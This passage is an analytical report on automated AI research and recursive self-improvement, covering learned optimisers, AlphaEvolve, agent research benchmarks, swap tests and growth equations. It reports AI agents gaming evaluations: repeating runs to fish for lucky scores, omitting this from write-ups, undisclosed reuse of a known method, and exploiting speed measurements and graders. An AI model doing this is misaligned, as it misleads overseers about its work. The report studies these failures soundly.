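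The system improved this rule by following a gradient rather than by random mutation. It computed how a small change in the meta-network would have altered the agents' recent updates and, through them, the reward the agents collected. Meta-training on 57 Atari games took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores. The resulting rule outscored every published rule on those games, including the one used by MuZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing system. It also did better than strong hand-designed rules on ProcGen, a set of games it had not been trained on. A version meta-trained on 103 environments generalised better still. The team found that some of the unlabelled numbers rose shortly before large rewards or changes in the agent's behaviour, so the agents had learned to predict something useful that nobody had specified.

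This is the strongest of the results without language models, because the rule beat experts' work and kept its advantage on new tasks. People still supplied the games and their rewards, the form of both networks and the measure of distance from the targets. They also had the agents make one conventional prediction, the value of each action. People had also designed the reinforcement-learning method that the outer loop used to estimate its gradient, much as they had designed Adam, which the outer loops for learned optimisers use.

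### Whole algorithms from basic operations

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed nearly all the assumptions built into the other searches. Each candidate was a program with three functions: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from the correct answer. Each function was a list of instructions chosen from 65 mathematical operations, most of them at secondary-school level. The search space included no predefined networks, gradients or layers, and the programs started out empty.

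Evolution again generated candidate programs, by inserting, removing or changing instructions. The evaluator ran each program on small problems, such as distinguishing two classes of CIFAR-10 images after reducing each image to a handful of numbers. One processor core could score between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second, and the larger experiments used thousands of cores. This speed was necessary because an acceptable program can be as rare as one in 10¹², even for a simple task.

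Over a long run, the programs came to include a linear model, then gradient descent, then a two-layer network with correctly computed gradients. Some runs added refinements researchers already used, such as averaging the weights over time and adding noise to the inputs. The best program classified 84.1% of unseen pictures correctly on the two-class problems, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network that people had designed and tuned.

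It is remarkable that blind mutation produced gradient descent at all, but the search mostly recovered techniques that were decades old. People had supplied less than in architecture search, but the program's computation went into rediscovering what they left out, which was feasible only on tiny problems. People also still chose the tasks, the division into three functions, and a memory made of numbers, vectors and matrices, which suits machine learning well.

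### Language models as proposers

Almost every random change to a program makes it worse or breaks it. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and research, so a far larger share of the changes it proposes make sense. The search can therefore cover in effect any program without testing as many useless candidates as AutoML-Zero did. Human knowledge then enters the search through the model's training instead of through a short list of permitted operations.

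AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It works as follows.

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result.
2. AlphaEvolve draws some earlier versions and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A Gemini language model responds with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement. A fast model makes many proposals, and a stronger, slower one adds fewer but better ones.
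4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program through the scoring function. Quick tests come first, so that hopeless candidates cost little.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a varied collection of good programs and not just the current leader. The loop then returns to step 2.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists uses of AlphaEvolve from scheduling work in data centres to designing circuits. One use sped up the training of Gemini, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on. A chip handles a large matrix multiplication by splitting it into tiles, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tiles, scoring each candidate by its measured running time. The matrix multiplication kernel (a small program for one operation on the chip) ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had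 written, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

The two percentages differ so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If 23% faster means that the same work takes 1/1.23 of the time, the kernel's running time fell by 19%. For this to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. Bigger gains would require improvements to many parts of the process. AlphaEvolve did help speed up the training of the models that power it, but Novikov and colleagues themselves called the gains moderate and estimated that one pass around this loop takes months.

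The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler loop, called autoresearch, in March 2026. A language model agent edits the training code of a small language model and trains it for five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text falls and undoes it otherwise. It can run around a hundred experiments overnight. Karpathy wrote the instructions and kept the data and the scoring method fixed. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* reports a run of 126 experiments in which the loss fell by 2.8%, from 0.998 to 0.970. In a longer run, the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy applied them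 to a model twice as deep, and the time needed to train it to GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This transfer matters more than the score, since a five-minute limit could easily favour changes that help at first but harm longer training.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs of 18 language models on a public contest to train a network of 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from a well-tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the best human entry. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%.

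Because models had exploited the scoring in earlier runs, Prime Intellect required an agent claiming a record to train its recipe eight times on fixed random seeds. The average result had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts. The models mostly found the same ideas, and the stronger ones did better because they experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed parts that had stopped helping. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones in the published literature.

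### Tests of open-ended invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent one they had never seen. That method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics gives a language model a single score for each attempt. SDPO also uses the error messages and other comments that an attempt produces. The model can use this feedback to judge its own answer word by word, so it learns much more from each failure.

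Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, worth thousands of dollars, and a strong existing method to improve on. The agents had no internet access and had to do all the research themselves, from thinking of ideas to analysing the results. Neither found a useful innovation. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower, and at equal running time the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

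The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This is the same problem as with the 100 equal candidates, but here the proposer created it deliberately. It also makes the work less valuable, because a person has to check all of it.

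Newer models did better, but their results are not directly comparable with those of earlier models because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models had trouble implementing a known idea as well as finding a new one.

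*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment Salvaggio describes, which used unpublished papers. The researchers took the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

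The personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The low scores were not due to the engineering, as the agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the research itself. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors, and the reviewers found a few minor results interesting.

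The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were poor. The personas agent had set aside about 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six ways of detecting a change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method had an advantage. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have meant rejection without review.

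Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had also already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. That could lower a borderline score, but these papers do not seem to have been borderline. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, and nearly all the same failures occurred.

Other tests had similar results, with exceptions. *ResearchGym* (2026) found its agents impatient and too confident in weak hypotheses, yet in one run an agent beat the solution in a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. Agents can therefore get good results, but not reliably. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning problems in which agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short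 of the target.

### Why the evaluator matters so much

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that AI has made discoveries fastest where checking is formal and automatic and takes few resources. The record from AutoML-Zero to AlphaEvolve fits this claim. They distinguish two ways checking gets harder. A result may be slow or expensive to measure, as with a drug that needs years of trials. Or there may not yet be a measure that would show its value, because a new concept can prove useful through later questions that people could not have asked without it.

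At larger scale, the time and compute needed for each run already cause trouble on their own. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale* points out that most demonstrations of automated research use models about the size of GPT-2, where a failed run wastes only minutes. The lab's own system gave further training to a model of 30 billion parameters, in four rounds spread over several weeks, and had to rely on an internal test to choose between candidates. In the third round, the internal score rose to 0.93 while the score on a public leaderboard stayed at 0.85. The system detected the mismatch, changed its strategy and finished at 0.86. According to A-EVO Lab, that put it eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, with the top human entry at 0.87. This is an impressive result for a system running without human involvement, but it needed the public score to show that its internal score was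 no longer reliable.

However, an automatic score alone is not enough. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's contest but failed to improve performance on Epoch's task, which also had an automatic score. Two differences probably explain much of this. The contest rewarded accumulating small, mostly familiar improvements, while Epoch compared the models with a single new idea. Prime Intellect's scoring also made lucky runs almost useless, while the models in Epoch's test could spend their effort collecting them. The comparison is rough because Epoch's test covers only one human method, and because Sol beat Fable 5 there but finished far behind it in the contest.

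If a program could judge research reliably, people could use its verdicts to train models to do better research by reinforcement learning, much as they now use test results to train models to write better code. Kirgis and colleagues found some sign that an AI reviewer could make such judgements. Their agents could send it drafts, and it rejected every one and raised many of the faults that human experts later identified. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the experiment does not establish whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. The agents also responded to its criticisms by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

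## What makes self-improvement recursive, and how to test for it

Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which the changes a system retains make it better at producing further improvements. The definition turns on the improver, the part of a system that proposes or makes changes to it. Let g(s, I) be the average gain that an improver I achieves when it works on a system s with a fixed budget. Let I₀ be the improver at the start, and I₁ the improver after the system has been changing itself for a while. The improver has become better if

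g(s, I₁) > g(s, I₀)

where both improvers start from the same system and have the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, define a gain in the improver this way. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, ask for one thing more, which is that the better improver must help to produce its own next improvement. Otherwise a system could design a better improver, leave it on the shelf and carry on with the old one.

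Much of what people call recursive falls short of this. An architecture search may find a network that classifies photographs better, but that network plays no part in the next search. Repetition is not enough either. The search that found Lion built on its own best programs for many rounds, but the routine that altered them never changed. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that repeated optimisation alone does not make a process recursive. Being able to edit itself doesn't make a program recursive either, since a program allowed to rewrite its own improver may make it worse. AlphaEvolve is a borderline case because its faster kernel slightly reduced the computing time of the next round, but that doesn't show that the next model proposed better changes.

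### Five claims and what each one needs

Chen and colleagues separate five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems. Several of these claims depend on an audit, a test not used to choose the changes.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product gain | The final system is better than the initial one | An audit of both on new tasks, with equal budgets and an independent grader | A higher score on the tasks that guided the search |
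| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | An audit of each retained version on one fixed set of tasks | A single audit at the end |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when it runs again | At least two full reruns from the same start, each with an audit | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final product, or an improver that the system can edit |
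| Compounding | The gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost | A few successful rounds, or scores that rise faster and faster |

A loop can satisfy the first three claims even if its improver never changes, and many useful systems work this way. Only an improver gain makes a process recursive in the sense defined above. An improver gain does not require accumulation, because an improver can get better even when the system it works on has stopped improving. Good's argument requires compounding, which is a much stronger claim.

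### The swap test

In a swap test, experimenters give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the results. To see why this is necessary, suppose a coding agent solves 40% of a set of problems, and its original improver, A, raises this to 50% in a week. Over the following months, the system changes both itself and its improver. By the time it solves 70%, it has a new improver, B, which raises the score to 74% in a week.

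B's gain was less than half of A's, but B had the harder job because the easy problems were already solved. To compare them fairly, the experimenters give A and B each a copy of the original 40% agent, with a week and the same amount of computation to improve it, and then test the resulting agents on new problems. If A's copy reaches 50% and B's reaches 56%, B is the better improver by six points from that starting point.

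It is just as easy to conclude that a later improver is better than an earlier one when it isn't. Chen and colleagues describe two systems that both score zero, but any improver would raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If the earlier improver works on the first system and the later improver on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally able. Both improvers therefore have to start from identical copies of a system, not just from systems with equal scores. More data from the same run will not solve the problem, because the system and its improver change together and the run never shows what the old improver would have done with the new system.

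One published example comes from MetaRSI. Its developers made two copies of a released version and had the original improver work on one and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget and sealed test data. Chen and colleagues report that the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, almost 50% more.

Researchers more often run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. This tests whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a full run. But the systems in the two runs soon differ, so the comparison does not show that the later improver would beat the earlier one on the same task.

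A swap test also needs to be repeated. If reruns of the same improver typically differ by five points, a single six-point difference means little. Each repetition may take days of computing, which is a large part of why the test is rare.

### How noise and shared errors imitate progress

In a self-improvement loop, picking the best of many noisy scores does more than flatter the winner, as it did with the 100 equal candidates. It can also produce what looks like a history of steady progress. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a loop accepts any proposal that scores higher than the current version, although no proposal is actually better. If the scores differ only by independent random errors, the i-th score has a one in i chance of being the highest so far. With N proposals after the initial system, the expected number of accepted changes is therefore

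1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

The expected number of accepted changes is 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. A chart of the best score so far rises in steps, as it would if the system were improving, but the average gain on an independent test is zero. The formula is a benchmark rather than a prediction because it assumes independent errors, and real errors are rarely independent, since the candidates usually face the same tasks. If every candidate had exactly the same error, the loop would accept nothing.

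The effect occurred in a system called Athanor, where 19 of 23 leading candidates scored higher on their first evaluation than they averaged on later ones. Researchers can estimate the false gain by running the same loop with shuffled feedback. They can also use an acceptance rule that allows for noise. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which one such rule, REUSE, reduced the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero.

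New test tasks do not help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the search. Let b be the amount by which that judge overrates a system, and λ the fraction of this bias that the final grader shares. If the grader's other errors average out, then

measured gain − true gain = λ × (b at the end − b at the start)

Suppose λ is 0.6 and a loop learns to write longer answers, which raises the judge's bias by 5 points. The final test will then overstate progress by 3 points. Using a different model as the final grader may not make λ small. In one self-play experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share that matched the correct answer stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

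A grader can also be exploited without any language model. In a robotics experiment, the evaluator counted an arm as having reached its target once it touched the surface of an imaginary sphere, and the agent learned to stop on that surface. The loop kept accepting changes that passed its tests, but over 123 rounds the robot never completed the task.

A swap test can have the same problem. If the grader shares the judge's errors, the winning improver may only have become better at getting high scores from the judge.

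### Learned optimisers that trained one another

The purest closed loop in this field is also one of the earlier ones. Its forerunner was *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), in which Luke Metz and others used a finished learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch. The paper compares this to a self-hosting compiler, a program that translates code, including its own, into a form a computer can run. But the optimiser that did the training did not change, and an ordinary optimiser had trained it.

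Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed the hand-written optimiser. They had ten randomly initialised learned optimisers train one another in a system with three nested layers.

1. In the base layer, a learned optimiser trained a target model, such as an image classifier or a small language model.
2. In the middle layer, a learned optimiser from the same population adjusted the parameters of the one in the base layer, to make it better at training target models.
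3. In the outer layer, a selection process called population-based training decided which optimisers to keep and which should do the training.

About every three hours, the outer layer picked two optimisers at random and compared them on 100 tasks. It kept the parameters of the better one, along with the optimiser that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different member of the population as the trainer. One time in ten, it also changed how many steps the optimiser ran before each gradient calculation, choosing from 200, 300, 400 and 800. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores.

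Progress was slow at first because untrained optimisers were training other untrained optimisers, and many runs diverged. After some days, the population matched Adam when Adam used a single learning rate for all tasks. By then the optimisers had also become much better at training each other, and progress sped up. They ended up outperforming Adam even when Metz and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately for each task.

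In this loop, the product and the improver are the same kind of object, so a better product can immediately serve as a better improver. The loop therefore meets the extra condition that Luo and colleagues set. It probably also meets the basic definition, at least for the early part of the run, because an optimiser that matches Adam on 100 varied tasks will almost certainly train another optimiser better than a random rule that diverges would.

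Metz and colleagues did not measure this feedback directly, but inferred it from a training curve that started slowly and then steepened. A fixed improver can also produce such a curve if the system becomes easier to improve once it has learned the basics. A swap test would have had an early and a late optimiser each train the same untrained optimiser for the same number of steps. A run with Adam in the middle layer would have shown how much of the acceleration depended on self-training. They reported neither test. Their final comparison with Adam used tasks from the training distribution, and VeLO later lost most of its advantage when the tasks changed.

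The loop could change only the numbers inside the optimisers, which optimiser trained which, and the number of steps between gradient calculations. People had fixed the form of the update rule, the tasks, the score, the size of the population and the selection process. The acceleration could therefore last only until the optimisers approached the best performance possible with a rule of that form. This shows that a loop can be recursive and have positive feedback, yet still be limited in how far it can improve.

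### Optimisers stacked on optimisers

Another way to have an optimiser work on optimisers is to stack them. Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Descent*, applied gradient descent to its own learning rate. To do this, the program has to know how the loss would change if the learning rate changed. For plain gradient descent the answer depends only on the last two gradients, and the new learning rate is

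αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + κ (gₜ · gₜ₋₁)

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. α rises when two successive gradients point the same way, because the last step was too short, and falls when they point in opposite directions, because the last step overshot.

This introduces a new setting, κ, which somebody has to choose. But another optimiser can adjust κ, a further one can adjust that optimiser's setting, and so on for any number of levels. Chandra and colleagues worked out how to compute the necessary slopes automatically, so nobody has to derive a formula for each level.

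On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 had a test error of 8.99%, which fell to 4.81% when a second optimiser adjusted the learning rate. Adam's error fell from 4.67% to 3.03% when gradient descent adjusted its settings. The taller the stack of optimisers, the less the results depended on the initial settings, which saves people a good deal of trial and error.

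These towers are recursive in a programmer's sense, because a procedure applies to a copy of itself, but they aren't examples of recursive self-improvement. Every level runs the same hand-written rule throughout, and the tower's gains don't make any level better at adjusting the one below. Those gains are useful, but they are limited to what the original formula can achieve with good settings, so adding more levels would not turn gradient descent into Muon. On a text-prediction task, the stacked version of Adam reached a perplexity of 5.41, while Adam with an expert-chosen learning rate reached 5.27, a difference well within the variation between runs. On an image task, the second optimiser reproduced the effect of an expert-designed learning-rate schedule and found a schedule of much the same shape.

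### Programs that rewrite their own code

A system that can rewrite its code can change in far more ways than one that adjusts numbers in a fixed rule. It also needs a way to decide which rewrites to keep.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, searches for proofs and rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the change increases its expected utility, a measure of how well it should do at its goal (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). This rules out both lucky scores and biased judges, provided that the machine's assumptions about the world are right. But such proofs are almost never available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on its task and how the underlying model was trained. No theorem settles that, so there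 is no experimental record to judge the Gödel machine by.

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with test results. It is a coding agent made up of a language model and Python code that contains the agent's prompts, tools and working methods. The agent rewrites this code but does not change the model.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
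2. The parent studies the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the best agents face a total of 200.
4. Working agents join the archive even if they score below their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agents solved 50% of tasks on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, they rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. They had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The product gain looks solid, since it also carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0%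 of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

Some evidence suggests that the evolved agents were better improvers than the original agent. In a second version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains faded quickly. But this compares two full runs, one with a changing improver and one with a fixed improver, so it is not a swap test. Zhang and colleagues could have run a swap test with the agents they already had, by having the original agent and the best evolved agent improve identical copies of some early agent.

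They assumed instead that an agent that is better at programming is also better at reprogramming itself. This is reasonable because both are programming tasks, but later work gives some grounds for doubt. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. Chen and colleagues cite its results as evidence that an agent's own score can diverge from the scores of its descendants, so the best programmer in the archive may not produce the best descendants.

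The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change its archive or how it chose parents, and it never retrained its language model. Hyperagents, published in 2026, makes the modification procedure editable. However, its main transfer experiment moved the improver to new tasks together with the agent it had been improving, so Chen and colleagues could not count the experiment as a swap test.

### AIDE² and a direct test of the improver

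The company Weco built AIDE² to improve an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent edits code to raise a score on tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite if the research agent then does better on data it could not see while working. Every version has the same budget, so none can score higher by using a larger one.

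In one eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 changes and accepted seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The accepted changes included a method for switching between strategies when progress stalled and a way of summarising past attempts that made some prompts about 50 times shorter.

The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement. Two further runs accepted two and four, so the three runs averaged 4.3, and a loop with 99 worthless proposals would average 4.2 by chance. When Weco's researchers replayed the test runs, they found that at least one mechanism in the final agent, meant to avoid lucky high scores, had never affected which solution the agent chose. Another change repaired a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one of them failed. The repair was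 sensible, but it may account for part of the rise in the grade.

Tests on other tasks provide much better evidence. On four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the production agent. In a separate test, agents had to write faster code for single operations on a chip, and Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the gains survived in a real training run. The final agent cheated by exploiting the speed measurement in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for the production agent. The product gain is therefore real, but it is less certain that gains accumulated, because the version from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks.

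The agent in the outer loop was Weco's production agent, which did not change during the eight days. The loop improved the research agent, but the improved agent never replaced the production agent in the outer loop. By the definition at the start of this section, the main run was therefore repeated optimisation by a fixed improver.

Srikanth and colleagues saw this and ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. They used the best research agent from the first half of the run as the improver in three new runs of 50 steps each, and the production agent as the improver in three more. All six runs started from the same research agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the discovered agent got close to their final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but with three runs on each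 side this difference could easily be chance. The team calls the result inconclusive and says that a decisive test would cost too much.

The tie is still informative, because an agent produced by a few dozen automatic rewrites did the improver's job with no obvious loss of quality compared with one that people had worked on for two years. For improvement to accelerate, though, each generation has to be better at that job than the last, and there was no sign of this in the ignition test.

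### RSI-Opt and the level that stays fixed

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) applies language models to optimisers. One agent monitors a network's training and can rewrite the optimiser at up to 20 points during the run. A second agent, the meta-agent, uses the records of earlier runs to rewrite the first agent's policy, which consists of a prompt, a playbook of lessons, a library of tested code and a timetable for decisions.

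Over five generations, the meta-agent produced 20 new policies. Lu and colleagues scored each one by how far it beat the ordinary training recipe, in units of the recipe's normal variation between runs. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, the score rose from 10.5 to 14.3 on the three tasks that guided the search but fell from 5.2 to 4.9 on six other tasks. On those six tasks, the same policy raised GPT-5.5's score from −0.4 to 3.1 and GPT-6.1's from 0.8 to 4.3. The evolved policy apparently gave the GPT models knowledge they lacked, while Opus had less to gain from it.

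The later generations also became more specialised. With Opus, the average score on the three held-out machine-learning tasks rose from 8.7 to 9.8 after one generation, then fell to 7.5 after three and ended at 8.2. The first generation added general advice, such as making an early change carefully and letting the learning rate decay. Later generations filled the playbook with recipes for the three training tasks.

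Whether an improver got better depends on which level of the system we consider. The agent that rewrites optimisers is itself an improver, and Lu and colleagues compared its original and evolved versions from the same starting points with the same number of decisions. The evolved version did better on familiar tasks, with mixed results elsewhere. But the agent improves an optimiser for a training run, and that optimiser is not part of the agent. A meta-agent improves the agent, and Lu and colleagues state that the meta-agent's own instructions and model never changed. They add that they would need a control with a matched budget to show that building on earlier policies works better than making independent proposals.

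Other loops also have a fixed level of this kind. The fixed level was the selection process in the experiment by Metz and colleagues, the archive and the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the outer-loop agent in AIDE². A fixed level doesn't rule out recursive improvement below it, but it limits which parts of the system the feedback can improve.

### How often researchers test the improver

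To check how common the necessary evidence is, Chen and colleagues searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, more than 100 of which had appeared since the beginning of September. Of the 173 papers, 114 reported building and testing a system meant to improve something, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

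Of the 90, 60% (54) tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in selection. Only 20 (22%) ran the full loop at least twice and audited the results, and most of the rest reported a single run or did not say how many they had done. Just 33 compared the loop with another method on an equal budget. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether a simpler search with the same resources would have done as well.

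Twenty-six papers claimed a better improver, and 23 of them made a related comparison. Four compared an earlier improver with a later one, using the same starting points and matched budgets. Three more used the same starting points but did not state that the budgets matched. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a full run, and nine made some other comparison, such as one with the evaluator frozen.

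The counts have weaknesses. A language model did the first round of classification. When people independently checked a random sample, a third reader sided with them over the model in 174 of 177 disagreements. The model's errors mostly made the evidence look better than it was. In the checked sample, only 45% of the self-described recursive systems had a fully separate test and 14% had audited reruns. The figure of four is more reliable because an independent coder assessed all 26 papers without seeing the earlier classifications. The search missed any work that avoids the phrase. An improver that lacks a test may still have got better.

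Even the four proper comparisons gave mixed results. The updated improver was better in MetaRSI and in Sivia, a system that revises an agent's stored skills. In MASS, where one model was the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser, scores from model judges rose, but results stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code. STOP, the oldest of the four, applies a code-improving program to its own source. The self-improved version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so whether the loop was recursive depended on the model used.

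These results show that a system can improve its own improver, at least for about one step and on tasks that a computer can score. Showing that these gains compound would require a series of swap tests in which each new improver had a larger advantage than the last. Wu and colleagues conclude from their survey that existing studies have not established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

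## When feedback accelerates: the mathematics

A system can get better at improving itself and still level off. If gains start at 10% and halve with every round, as in Chalmers's case of diminishing returns, the system never gets past about 1.21 times its starting level. If every round adds 10%, the system reaches 2.59 times its starting level after ten rounds and can keep growing without limit. If the gains grow by a tenth each round, from 10% to 11% to 12.1% and so on, it reaches 4.36 times its starting level after ten rounds.

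Gains may shrink even as the improver gets better, because the remaining improvements become harder to find. A swap test could reveal whether the improver is getting better. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

### The growth equation

Most models replace the separate rounds with continuous growth:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the system's capability or efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. When p is 1, doubling A also doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When p is 1.2, each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by 15%. When p is 0.8, each doubling lowers it by 13%. The table gives A for these three exponents when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

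| Time | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 1 year | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 2 years | 5.38 | 7.39 | 12.9 |
| 4 years | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | unbounded |

For any exponent other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p − 1))

When p is 1.2, the bracket shrinks to zero after five years, and A rises towards a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity. But the curves look much the same early on: after six months the highest is only 5% above the lowest, and few measures of AI progress are precise enough to detect that difference. After four years the highest is 165 times the lowest.

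Toby Ord of Oxford University, who worked through this mathematics in his paper for Forethought, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation may describe a long stretch of growth well and then fail as the system approaches some limit. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of a famous 1960 model that predicted world population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth had been accelerating, but it later slowed, and the United Nations has projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

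### Where the exponent comes from

Models of AI research borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve.

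With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate therefore falls as A rises. Automation can reverse this, because more efficient AI means more AI researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C, and that A is the number of AI researchers each unit of compute can run. Then L = CA, and

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

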